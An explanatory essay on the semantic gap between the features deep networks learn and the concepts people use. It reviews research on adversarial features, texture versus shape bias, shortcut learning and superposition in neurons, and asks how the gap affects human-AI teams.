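# The semantic gap between deep network features and human concepts, and its effect on human-AI teams

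## Network features, human concepts and the gap between them

The semantic gap is the mismatch between the features a machine extracts from data and the meaning those data have for a person. The term comes from research on searching image collections, but researchers now apply it mostly to deep neural networks. These are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic and learn their settings from examples. They sort photographs and medical scans by numerical patterns, while people sort the same pictures by properties they can point to and name, such as a striped chest or an irregular border. Some researchers hold that this difference makes it hard for people and machines to make decisions together and makes people trust the machines less. This view combines several claims that need to be defined before anyone can test them.

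### From a photograph to a label

Suppose a birdwatcher and a classifier (a network that assigns inputs to categories) both have to identify a small brown bird on a fence. The birdwatcher notices a streaked breast, a dark spot where the streaks meet and a long, rounded tail, and calls it a song sparrow. The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers.

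Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through a simple function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, recount what Zeiler and Fergus saw in 2014 when they inspected a well-known image network: early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Near the end, the classifier has boiled the photograph down to a shorter list, say 2,048 numbers. A list of this kind is a representation, the numbers by which a network encodes an input at some layer. The last step gives every species a score:

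score of species k = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈

The h's are the representation, the w's are the weights set in training for species k, and the species with the highest score becomes the label. The network labels the bird "song sparrow", as the birdwatcher did, but no step in its calculation has to correspond to "streaked breast, therefore sparrow".

Designers choose how a deep network learns, but training determines what it learns. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that early machine learning usually required researchers to design the features themselves, whereas a deep network forms its own. The paper cites a network that was trained only to sort images into categories but developed detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which it used to detect cars. A person would have picked these parts too, so the claim that network features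 are foreign to people needs evidence.

A network feature is a pattern in the input that a network has learned to detect. The word "feature" can mean either the internal component that does the encoding or the property that the component stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from philosophy to separate these meanings, calling the component the vehicle and the property the content. In the sparrow example, the content might be streaks and the vehicle some arrangement among the 2,048 numbers.

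What sort of arrangement? *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts a common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis the list of numbers h for an input x is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Each φ is a list of numbers giving the direction in which the network encodes one feature, and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. If the network had a feature for streaks, a heavily streaked bird would produce a large f(x). The φ for that feature might have nonzero values in one position or in hundreds.

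A human concept is a way of grouping things that a person can recognise, reason with and usually name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) define a concept more broadly as "a unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. For example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. Machines can also have concepts under this definition, and some authors write of "machine concepts". An attribute is narrower than a concept. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) define attributes as properties that are observable in images, have names given by people and typically recur across categories, such as "striped" or "four-legged". "Sparrow" is a concept, while "streaked" is an attribute that sparrows share with thrushes.

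### The gap in image retrieval, and attributes as a bridge

In the 1990s the number of digital pictures available to ordinary users grew very quickly, and researchers built programs that searched images by colour, texture and shape. In 2000 Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed some 200 works in this field in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*. They attributed most of the disappointment with early systems to a failure to recognise the semantic gap, which they defined as a "lack of coincidence" between what a computer can extract from a picture and what the picture means "for a user in a given situation". A program may match two photographs because both have certain shades of blue in their upper parts. This works quite well for finding outdoor scenes, although nothing in the program refers to the sky. The database can select pictures only by computed similarity,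 which may not match the similarity in meaning that the user wants.

The last words of that definition tie the gap to a particular user with a particular purpose. A birdwatcher and a picture editor looking for an image of spring will interpret the same photograph of a sparrow differently, so a system could suit one and fail the other. Smeulders and colleagues also expected the gap to be wide for a mixed collection, such as the images on the internet, and usually smaller for a narrow one, such as frontal portraits against a clear background. They distinguished it from what they called the sensory gap, the loss of information between an object in the world and a recording of it. If a leaf hides the sparrow's breast in the photograph, for example, that information is missing for both the classifier and a birdwatcher who has only the photograph.

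Twenty years later, *CBIR and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), on content-based image retrieval (CBIR), still listed the semantic gap among the field's main challenges, after at least two revolutions in method. But the problem had changed. A count of blue pixels is easy to understand but captures too little. A deep network captures enough to produce the word "sparrow", but it is hard to understand how it does so. People who now write about the semantic gap between networks and their users mostly mean this later problem, and a remedy for the older one may not help with it.

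Attributes looked like a remedy for both. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted a system that could recognise an animal without any training pictures of it. They took a table from psychology that records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and gathered pictures of those animals. ISTA's download page, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 images. The system learns to detect the attributes from some of the animals. A person then describes a new animal by its attributes alone, and the system looks for pictures that fit the description.

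*Towards Visual Explainable Active Learning for Zero-Shot Classification* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a zebra by four attributes, black, white, striped and water, as [1, 1, 1, 0]. If the attribute detectors gave a photograph the invented scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.1, the differences from the zebra's description would add up to 0.45. For a polar bear, described as [0, 1, 0, 1], they would add up to 2.95. The classifier would choose zebra because its total is smaller, even if no zebra appeared in training, and a person could follow every step from the detectors onwards.

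In 2013, Parikh's *Visual Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication* proposed using this technique more generally. Machines can detect attributes and people can understand them, so each can use them to communicate with the other. A user could ask for a face like the one shown but thinner. A system could justify its answer by describing the animal as white and furry, or warn that it may fail on blurred pictures. Parikh was already considering human-machine teams, and mentioned technologies that outperform people but go unused because their operators do not trust them enough.

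The proposal's weakness is its detectors. The detector for "striped" is a learned program labeled by the people who built it, and it may respond to the grassland around striped animals rather than to stripes. The animal table lists attributes by species, not by picture, so a zebra photographed from too far away to show its stripes still counts as striped. Jia and colleagues add that some attributes people propose do not help classification and a few make it worse. A detector can therefore be labeled with a human word without matching the human concept, and models that decide only through named attributes have the same problem.

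### Three forms of mismatch

The birdwatcher and the classifier can agree on "song sparrow" and still be mismatched, in ways that call for different remedies.

A classifier and a birdwatcher may weigh the same properties differently. Suppose the song sparrows in the training photographs sat on fences more often than other species did. The classifier then gives some weight to the fence, which the birdwatcher ignores when identifying the bird. Because "fence" is an ordinary word, anyone who discovers the fence's influence can warn the birdwatcher in one sentence, and new training photographs may remove that influence.

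Or the classifier may use a human concept but encode it in a form that people cannot read. It could rely on the streaks as much as the birdwatcher does, but encode them across hundreds of numbers, each of which also varies with other things. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect networks commonly encode features this way, in nearly perpendicular directions that run across many neurons (a neuron is a single unit of a layer and contributes one number to the layer's list). In that case, the person and the classifier already use the same concept, so they need a translation between its two forms, and the network does not need to change.

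Finally, the classifier may use a regularity for which people have no word, perhaps a fine-grained relation among feather edges that separates two species and that no birdwatcher has noticed. Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping sets, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, and place such regularities in the part of M outside H. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move, the 37th of the second game, surprised both Lee and the commentators. A warning or a translation helps little with such regularities, because the person first has to learn something new.

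These forms can overlap. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on careful inspection. An apparent streak detector would then be detecting something close to streaks. However, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume human and machine concepts differ, and the extent of the difference is an empirical question.

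### The team and the argument

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that contribute to one decision, usually with the person deciding last. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), the person also remains accountable for the result.

Trust is the person's attitude that the machine will do well, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends questionnaires for measuring trust in explainable AI (XAI) and observation for measuring reliance. For instance, researchers can observe how far people move from their own first estimate towards the machine's. A birdwatcher who counts 40 birds in a flock, gets an estimate of 60 from the machine and settles on 50 has moved halfway. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Raees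 and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Complementarity means that the team does better than either the person or the machine alone.

With these terms the argument can be put precisely. Jia and colleagues come close to stating all of it in one paragraph: networks recognise objects by "enigmatic features", people describe classes by interpretable attributes, and the gap between the two "seriously hinders the effectiveness of human-AI teaming". They add that an analyst who does not understand the state of the machine will not trust it. Set out in steps:

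1. Deep networks decide by features that people do not use.
2. People reason about the same things in attributes.
3. A person and a machine that share a decision need a shared description of the case.
4. Therefore the mismatch harms their collaboration and the person's trust.

Jia and colleagues assert this as the motive for a piece of software and do not test it. Their user study compares analysts who had the software's guidance with analysts who did not. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) still make this argument in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*. They attribute the immaturity of the field largely to the difficulty of communication between people and AI, and want to bridge the semantic gap by combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Their paper presents a conceptual framework with two illustrative use cases and does not test the premises either.

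Premise 1 is trivially true of the form that representations take, since nobody identifies birds by lists of 2,048 numbers. It is interesting only as a claim about what the representations contain. A network would support this claim if its answers changed with properties that people ignore, or if it grouped objects in ways people would not. Detectors for wheels and windows within networks count against it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap, contrary to the view that it will close by itself as models grow.

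Jia and colleagues, who support Premise 2, concede that people's use of attributes is mostly subconscious and hard to characterise, so their software draws attributes out of analysts by showing them two contrasting pictures. An experienced birdwatcher, for example, often recognises a sparrow at a glance and notices the streaks afterwards. If experiments showed that people's groupings depend heavily on things they cannot put into words, it would mean that people use attributes to justify their judgements but only partly to reach them.

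The best case for premise 3 is an argument by elimination from Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. If people and machines do not communicate in symbols that people already understand, either people must learn the machine's internal representations, or both sides must exchange raw material such as images and video, which would overload the person in any complicated task. But Kambhampati and colleagues ask only for a symbolic interface, and leave open whether the machine needs symbols for its internal reasoning. A team might also manage with much less than a description of the case. In the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which had more than 1,500 participants, explaining the machine's advice did not make teams significantly more accurate than simply displaying its confidence.

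Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that different features prevent a shared description. A good enough translation could make a shared description possible despite the different features. Some of the mismatch may also make the machine more useful to consult, because a partner who sees exactly what the birdwatcher sees will make the same mistakes.

A direct way to test whether the semantic gap affects human-AI teams is to narrow it, hold everything else fixed and see whether the team improves. Such a test should measure accuracy, reliance and trust, because one can change without the others. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes experiments in which people could correct a model's predicted attributes before it made its decision. The corrections raised trust, which the experimenters inferred from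 people's agreement with the model, but had only a limited effect on the accuracy of its final answers.

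## Why training favours features that people do not use

The main support for Premise 1, that deep networks decide by features people do not use, comes from how networks learn. In training, a classifier labels a picture, and a program compares that label with the correct one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such steps, the weights favour whatever features helped to predict the labels, whether or not a person would use those features or could even see them.

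Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They express this idea mathematically and test it on a training set that looks mislabelled to people.

### Useful features and robust features

Take a network that only has to separate song sparrows (y = +1) from other birds (y = −1). For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. They scale the numbers so that their average over all pictures is 0 and their variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

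E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E is the average over all the pictures and labels the task can produce. Suppose a "fence" feature is always +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label in 80% of pictures. The average is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful for finding song sparrows.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful when an opponent tampers with the pictures:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the inf taken over all δ in Δ(x)

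Here δ is a change to the pixels, Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes (usually ones too small to see), and "inf" means the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. Suppose a "streaks" feature also agrees with the label in 80% of pictures, and permitted changes can reverse it in only a further 5%. The average falls to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the feature is robust. A faint pixel pattern might agree with the label just as often, but if permitted changes can reverse it in every picture, its average falls to −1. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

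The paper's simplest error measure is −E[y · (b + Σ w·f(x))], where b is a constant and each feature f has its own weight w. Raising one feature's weight reduces this error at a rate of E[y · f(x)], which is 0.6 for each of the streaks, the fence and the faint pattern. The second definition plays no part in this calculation, so ordinary training does not favour the streaks. Engineers can change this with adversarial training, in which the network classifies each picture after the worst permitted change. The faint pattern then increases the error, so training lowers its weight.

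### A training set with the wrong labels

Researchers had known for years that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and many regarded them as aberrations. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes worked by reversing useful features, and tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
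2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick a category at random, say "cat".
3. Adjust the pixels by tiny amounts until the classifier answers "cat". A person still sees the same dog.
4. File the altered picture under "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new classifier on these pictures only, and test it on normal photographs with their normal labels.

If the changes were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have scored about 10%, no better than guessing. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs from the web, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

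In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A classifier that relied on visible features such as muzzles and paws would therefore call every dog in the test a cat. Accuracy still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

Patterns too faint for people to see can therefore carry enough information to classify ordinary photographs, and networks learn them even when they could rely on visible properties instead. It is harder to tell how much of the original 95.3% accuracy comes from such patterns, because in a normal training set the visible and invisible patterns support the same label. Some visible information may also have leaked into the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's measurement that this leak could account for a small amount of accuracy when the new labels were random. The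 leak does not explain the harder version well, because there the visible properties point to the wrong answer.

Not every adversarial example works through a useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn the task. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such examples separately and calls them "adversarial bugs".

The most awkward consequence for a human-AI team is that an explanation of the network's decision may not be both meaningful to people and faithful to what actually produced the decision. Ilyas and colleagues argue that nobody can expect both as long as the network relies on non-robust features. The explanation "It has a streaked breast" would leave out part of the cause, and a complete explanation would include patterns that look like noise.

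### Texture against shape

People can see fur and feathers, but a network might depend on such textures more than people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by setting texture against shape. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture. It was then the standard kind of image classifier.) They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same images.

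Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a widely used CNN), 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

One likely reason is that a network can do well on ImageNet using only small local details. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small squares, ignoring where they are. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, its top five guesses included the right category for 87.6% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If these squares are nearly enough, training puts little pressure on a network to learn how they fit together.

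Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The share of its answers that followed shape rather than texture was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

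The idea that networks classify images by texture and people by shape became very popular, but the test behind it, which used images whose shape and texture conflicted, has problems. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) notes that the "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that they took up more of the picture because they filled the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. Also, the cue a network favours when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it depends on in a normal photograph, where they agree.

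Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one property at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They used a filter to smooth away texture while keeping most edges, and converted pictures to grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the pictures. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

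| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A vision transformer is a newer design that can relate distant parts of a picture to one another, and CLIP is a training method that matches pictures with their captions. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four-fifths of its accuracy without texture but little more than a quarter after the 6-by-6 shuffle moved small pieces out of place, so it depended mainly on local shape. People also found this shuffle the hardest condition, but they did far better than the ResNet-50. Modern training removed much of the difference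 between networks and people, and the CLIP model came very close to the human profile.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements have their own weaknesses. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling adds artificial block edges, and some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the test.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a second re-examination, reached a similar conclusion about ResNet-50 by a different method. It found that people often could not agree on what the textures in the original test showed. Kim and colleagues also object to the test's score, a ratio that is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%. With clearer pictures and a new score, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared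 with 0.77 on the old test. They also think the suppression method handles fine texture incompletely.

So the popular version of the claim is wrong, or at least much too general, but CNNs with basic ImageNet training did rely on small local details more heavily than people do. Which features a network relies on also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of image, the medical networks relied more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. This would be expected if networks learn whatever features predict the label, since fields and housing estates differ more in texture than in outline.

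### Newer models

Many current systems are multimodal, meaning they take in pictures and text together. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original texture-shape test to multimodal models of the time. In a multiple-choice format, the models classified images by shape in 52.9% to 73.8% of cases, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Rewording the instructions could move the figure between 49% and 72%, which suggests that the models' reliance on shape is not fixed.

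More recent work mostly suggests that models are sensitive to shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that recent vision transformers contain enough shape information, such as whether a region is convex, to tell an object from its background. This held for several of them even when textures were randomised. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave objects made-up names and then altered the objects step by step. Both people and models treated changes of shape as the best reason to withhold the name, but the models kept using it for objects that people rejected. However, in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks still favoured texture on a set of small images, and training with language shifted them towards shape.

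Using the same kind of cue does not guarantee the same mistakes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, showed 45 models 80 solid black silhouettes, which contain no texture at all. They compared the models' errors with those of ten people, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong about a picture. If a person and a model each get 80% right independently, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these shared errors with people as much as people did with each other. All four were commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level.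 With so few pictures, the exact ranking means little, but the best models show that high accuracy and human-like errors can occur together.

Training on pictures with text may also introduce new tendencies. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of seven multimodal models on a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it. When asked to name the animal they saw, six of the models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials. This may be because words in a picture are often an excellent guide to its caption.

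### Shortcuts: the tench and the X-ray

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) regards many failures of deep networks as symptoms of relying on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues also found related problems in comparative psychology and education, so this reliance may be common to all kinds of learners.

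A well-known example is the tench, a freshwater fish with its own category in ImageNet. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the square image patches that gave their network the most evidence for "tench", they often found fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers often pose for photos holding the fish, so fingers predict the label well. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) also shows this link. When a program altered pictures until a classifier labelled them "tench", human hands and faces appeared in them.

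The network did learn something about what the fish looks like, though people sometimes tell this story as if it had not. In Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images*, the neuroscientist Thomas Serre describes an analysis in which the body of the fish carried 60% of the weight in the network's evidence, although an angler's face also contributed. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested the belief that a network fails on tench without people. The network recognised 40 out of 40 tench in people's hands and 39 out of 40 in a net. The drop in accuracy came from fish photographed under water.

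Multimodal models may also rely, to a mild degree, on objects that often appear alongside the one they are identifying. *SpurLens* (2025) compared how often five such models recognised a tench with and without a typical accompanying object, such as reeds or a fishing rod, and found gaps of 5 to 22 percentage points. These are the largest gaps among many candidate objects, so chance probably inflates them somewhat.

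In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, though the second figure is rough because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

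The network scored much lower on each hospital source alone than on the two combined, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's. The difference could arise because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai set, at 34.2% of X-rays against 1.2% in the NIH set. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the lungs show, scores 0.861 on the combined set.

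Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either source. The labels that mark the patient's left or right side were among the useful clues. They also assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network detected pneumonia about as well in X-rays from Indiana as in those from the sources it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on the training sources rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

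The source hospital is a useful clue because patients in the Mount Sinai set were much more likely to have pneumonia. A doctor could also use this fact, but would consider it separately from how the lungs look. The network's score combines the two, so a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from the lungs.

### Artefacts or real regularities?

One objection is that features such as fingers and hospital labels reflect careless data collection and reveal very little about networks. There is good evidence for this. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) includes photographs of bird feeders without birds that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". The shared error suggests a fault in the training pictures. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of chest X-rays for COVID-19. In the collection that computer scientists assembled,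 sharpness and contrast revealed which patients were ill. The three collections that medical professionals curated showed no such shortcuts.

Some researchers extend the objection to the imperceptible patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examined whether non-robust features remain useful when networks learn by other methods, including ones that do not use labels. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the 2023 paper concluded that these features help only in training with labels and are shortcuts specific to that method.

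Defenders of the real-regularities view reply that a pattern cannot be an accident of the training set if it classifies pictures the network has never seen. Different networks also seem to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their relabelled pictures, and those that learned most from the pictures were also most easily fooled by alterations designed for a ResNet-50. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such patterns in medical images too, where they look like noise to people.

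Success on a test set rules out luck, but it cannot show whether a feature reflects the patient's lungs or the X-ray department. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. The hospital labels would therefore pass easily, because they predict pneumonia in new X-rays from the same two sources. Testing at new hospitals is better, though imperfect. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks lost half their performance at new hospitals. Some shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned, also worked there, so part of the remaining performance was probably spurious too.

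The objection is therefore right about some features, but it is still unclear whether many imperceptible ones are artefacts. Premise 1 does not depend on the answer, because a network that diagnoses by hospital labels uses a feature its human partner does not, whether or not someone should have cleaned the data. The answer matters more for choosing a remedy. Better data can remove an artefact, but if a faint pattern in a scan indicates disease, removing it would make the machine worse.

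Training can also favour the features that people use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared the image regions that mattered to networks with those that people considered important. The best match was 38%, and the match declined as networks became more accurate. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network tested, reached only 22%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that when researchers included maps of the regions people considered important in training, a vision transformer's match rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy improved by 4%. The human-like features were therefore good enough for the task, but ordinary training did not favour them.

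## Whether individual neurons carry human concepts

A network that relies on a human concept, such as a streaked breast, may still store it in a form people cannot read. How hard that form is to translate depends largely on what individual neurons encode. If each neuron stood for one human concept, a researcher could label every neuron once, and anyone could then look up which concepts were active for a given picture.

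Early studies suggested that individual neurons do not always match single human concepts. In InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A single neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

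### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against conflating polysemanticity, which researchers observe, with superposition, which is a hypothesis about its cause. A neuron could also look polysemantic because it detects a single thing that the observer has no concept for.

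Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the hypothesis in very small networks. Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose they have to store three features: streaks, wheels and handwriting. Each feature gets a direction, and the three directions point as far apart as possible:

- streaks: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
- handwriting: (−0.5, −0.87)

A picture that contains only streaks has the representation (1, 0). The next layer measures a feature by multiplying the representation by that feature's direction, position by position, and adding the products. This gives 1 for streaks and −0.5 for each of the other two features. If the layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, the results are 1, 0 and 0, which match the features in the picture.

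When streaks and wheels appear together, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The same calculation then gives about 0.5 for streaks, 0.5 for wheels and 0 for handwriting, so both features look half as strong as they are. If all three appear, their directions cancel out and the calculation gives 0 for each. This interference causes few errors when the features are rare. If the features appear independently, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of pictures when each appears in 5% of them, compared with 50% when each appears in half.

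Neither neuron represents a single concept. The second neuron's activation rises for wheels, falls for handwriting and does not change for streaks. Inspecting one neuron at a time would reveal only odd mixtures of concepts, although someone who knew the three directions could read most pictures correctly.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, and eventually all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. So training can produce superposition, at least in networks that have fewer dimensions than features and learn from artificial data. The idea that the same process had produced the cat-and-car neuron was still a guess.

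*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if large networks do use superposition, rare features are the natural candidates for it, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. An unusual sign of disease would then be among the hardest features to read from a single neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accepted the hypothesis needed a way to find the hidden directions, and many turned to the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's representation h as a longer list in which most numbers are zero. It works in two steps:

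f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

W and b are learned settings, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each f measures the strength of one proposed feature, each d is that feature's direction, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h. Training reduces the quantity

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term grows when the copy is poor, and the right-hand term grows when many features are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

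The drawback is that people then study a copy, and if ĥ differs from h, the description misses some of what the original network does. *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026) discusses other complaints, including that training these autoencoders is more art than science and that they perform worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of detecting and controlling concepts in language models. Researchers also adopted the autoencoders before measuring their advantage very well. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had yet quantitatively compared how distinctly the autoencoders and the original neurons respond to different concepts.

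Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. If so, one of the main reasons for training a sparse autoencoder no longer applies.

### The case that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its classic evidence, some of which he had helped to find. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

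In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition, a group of connected neurons in which a car detector fed into several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should instead have packed more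 unrelated things into each neuron. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, though it concerns one family of image classifiers and depends on what the observer counts as easy to interpret.

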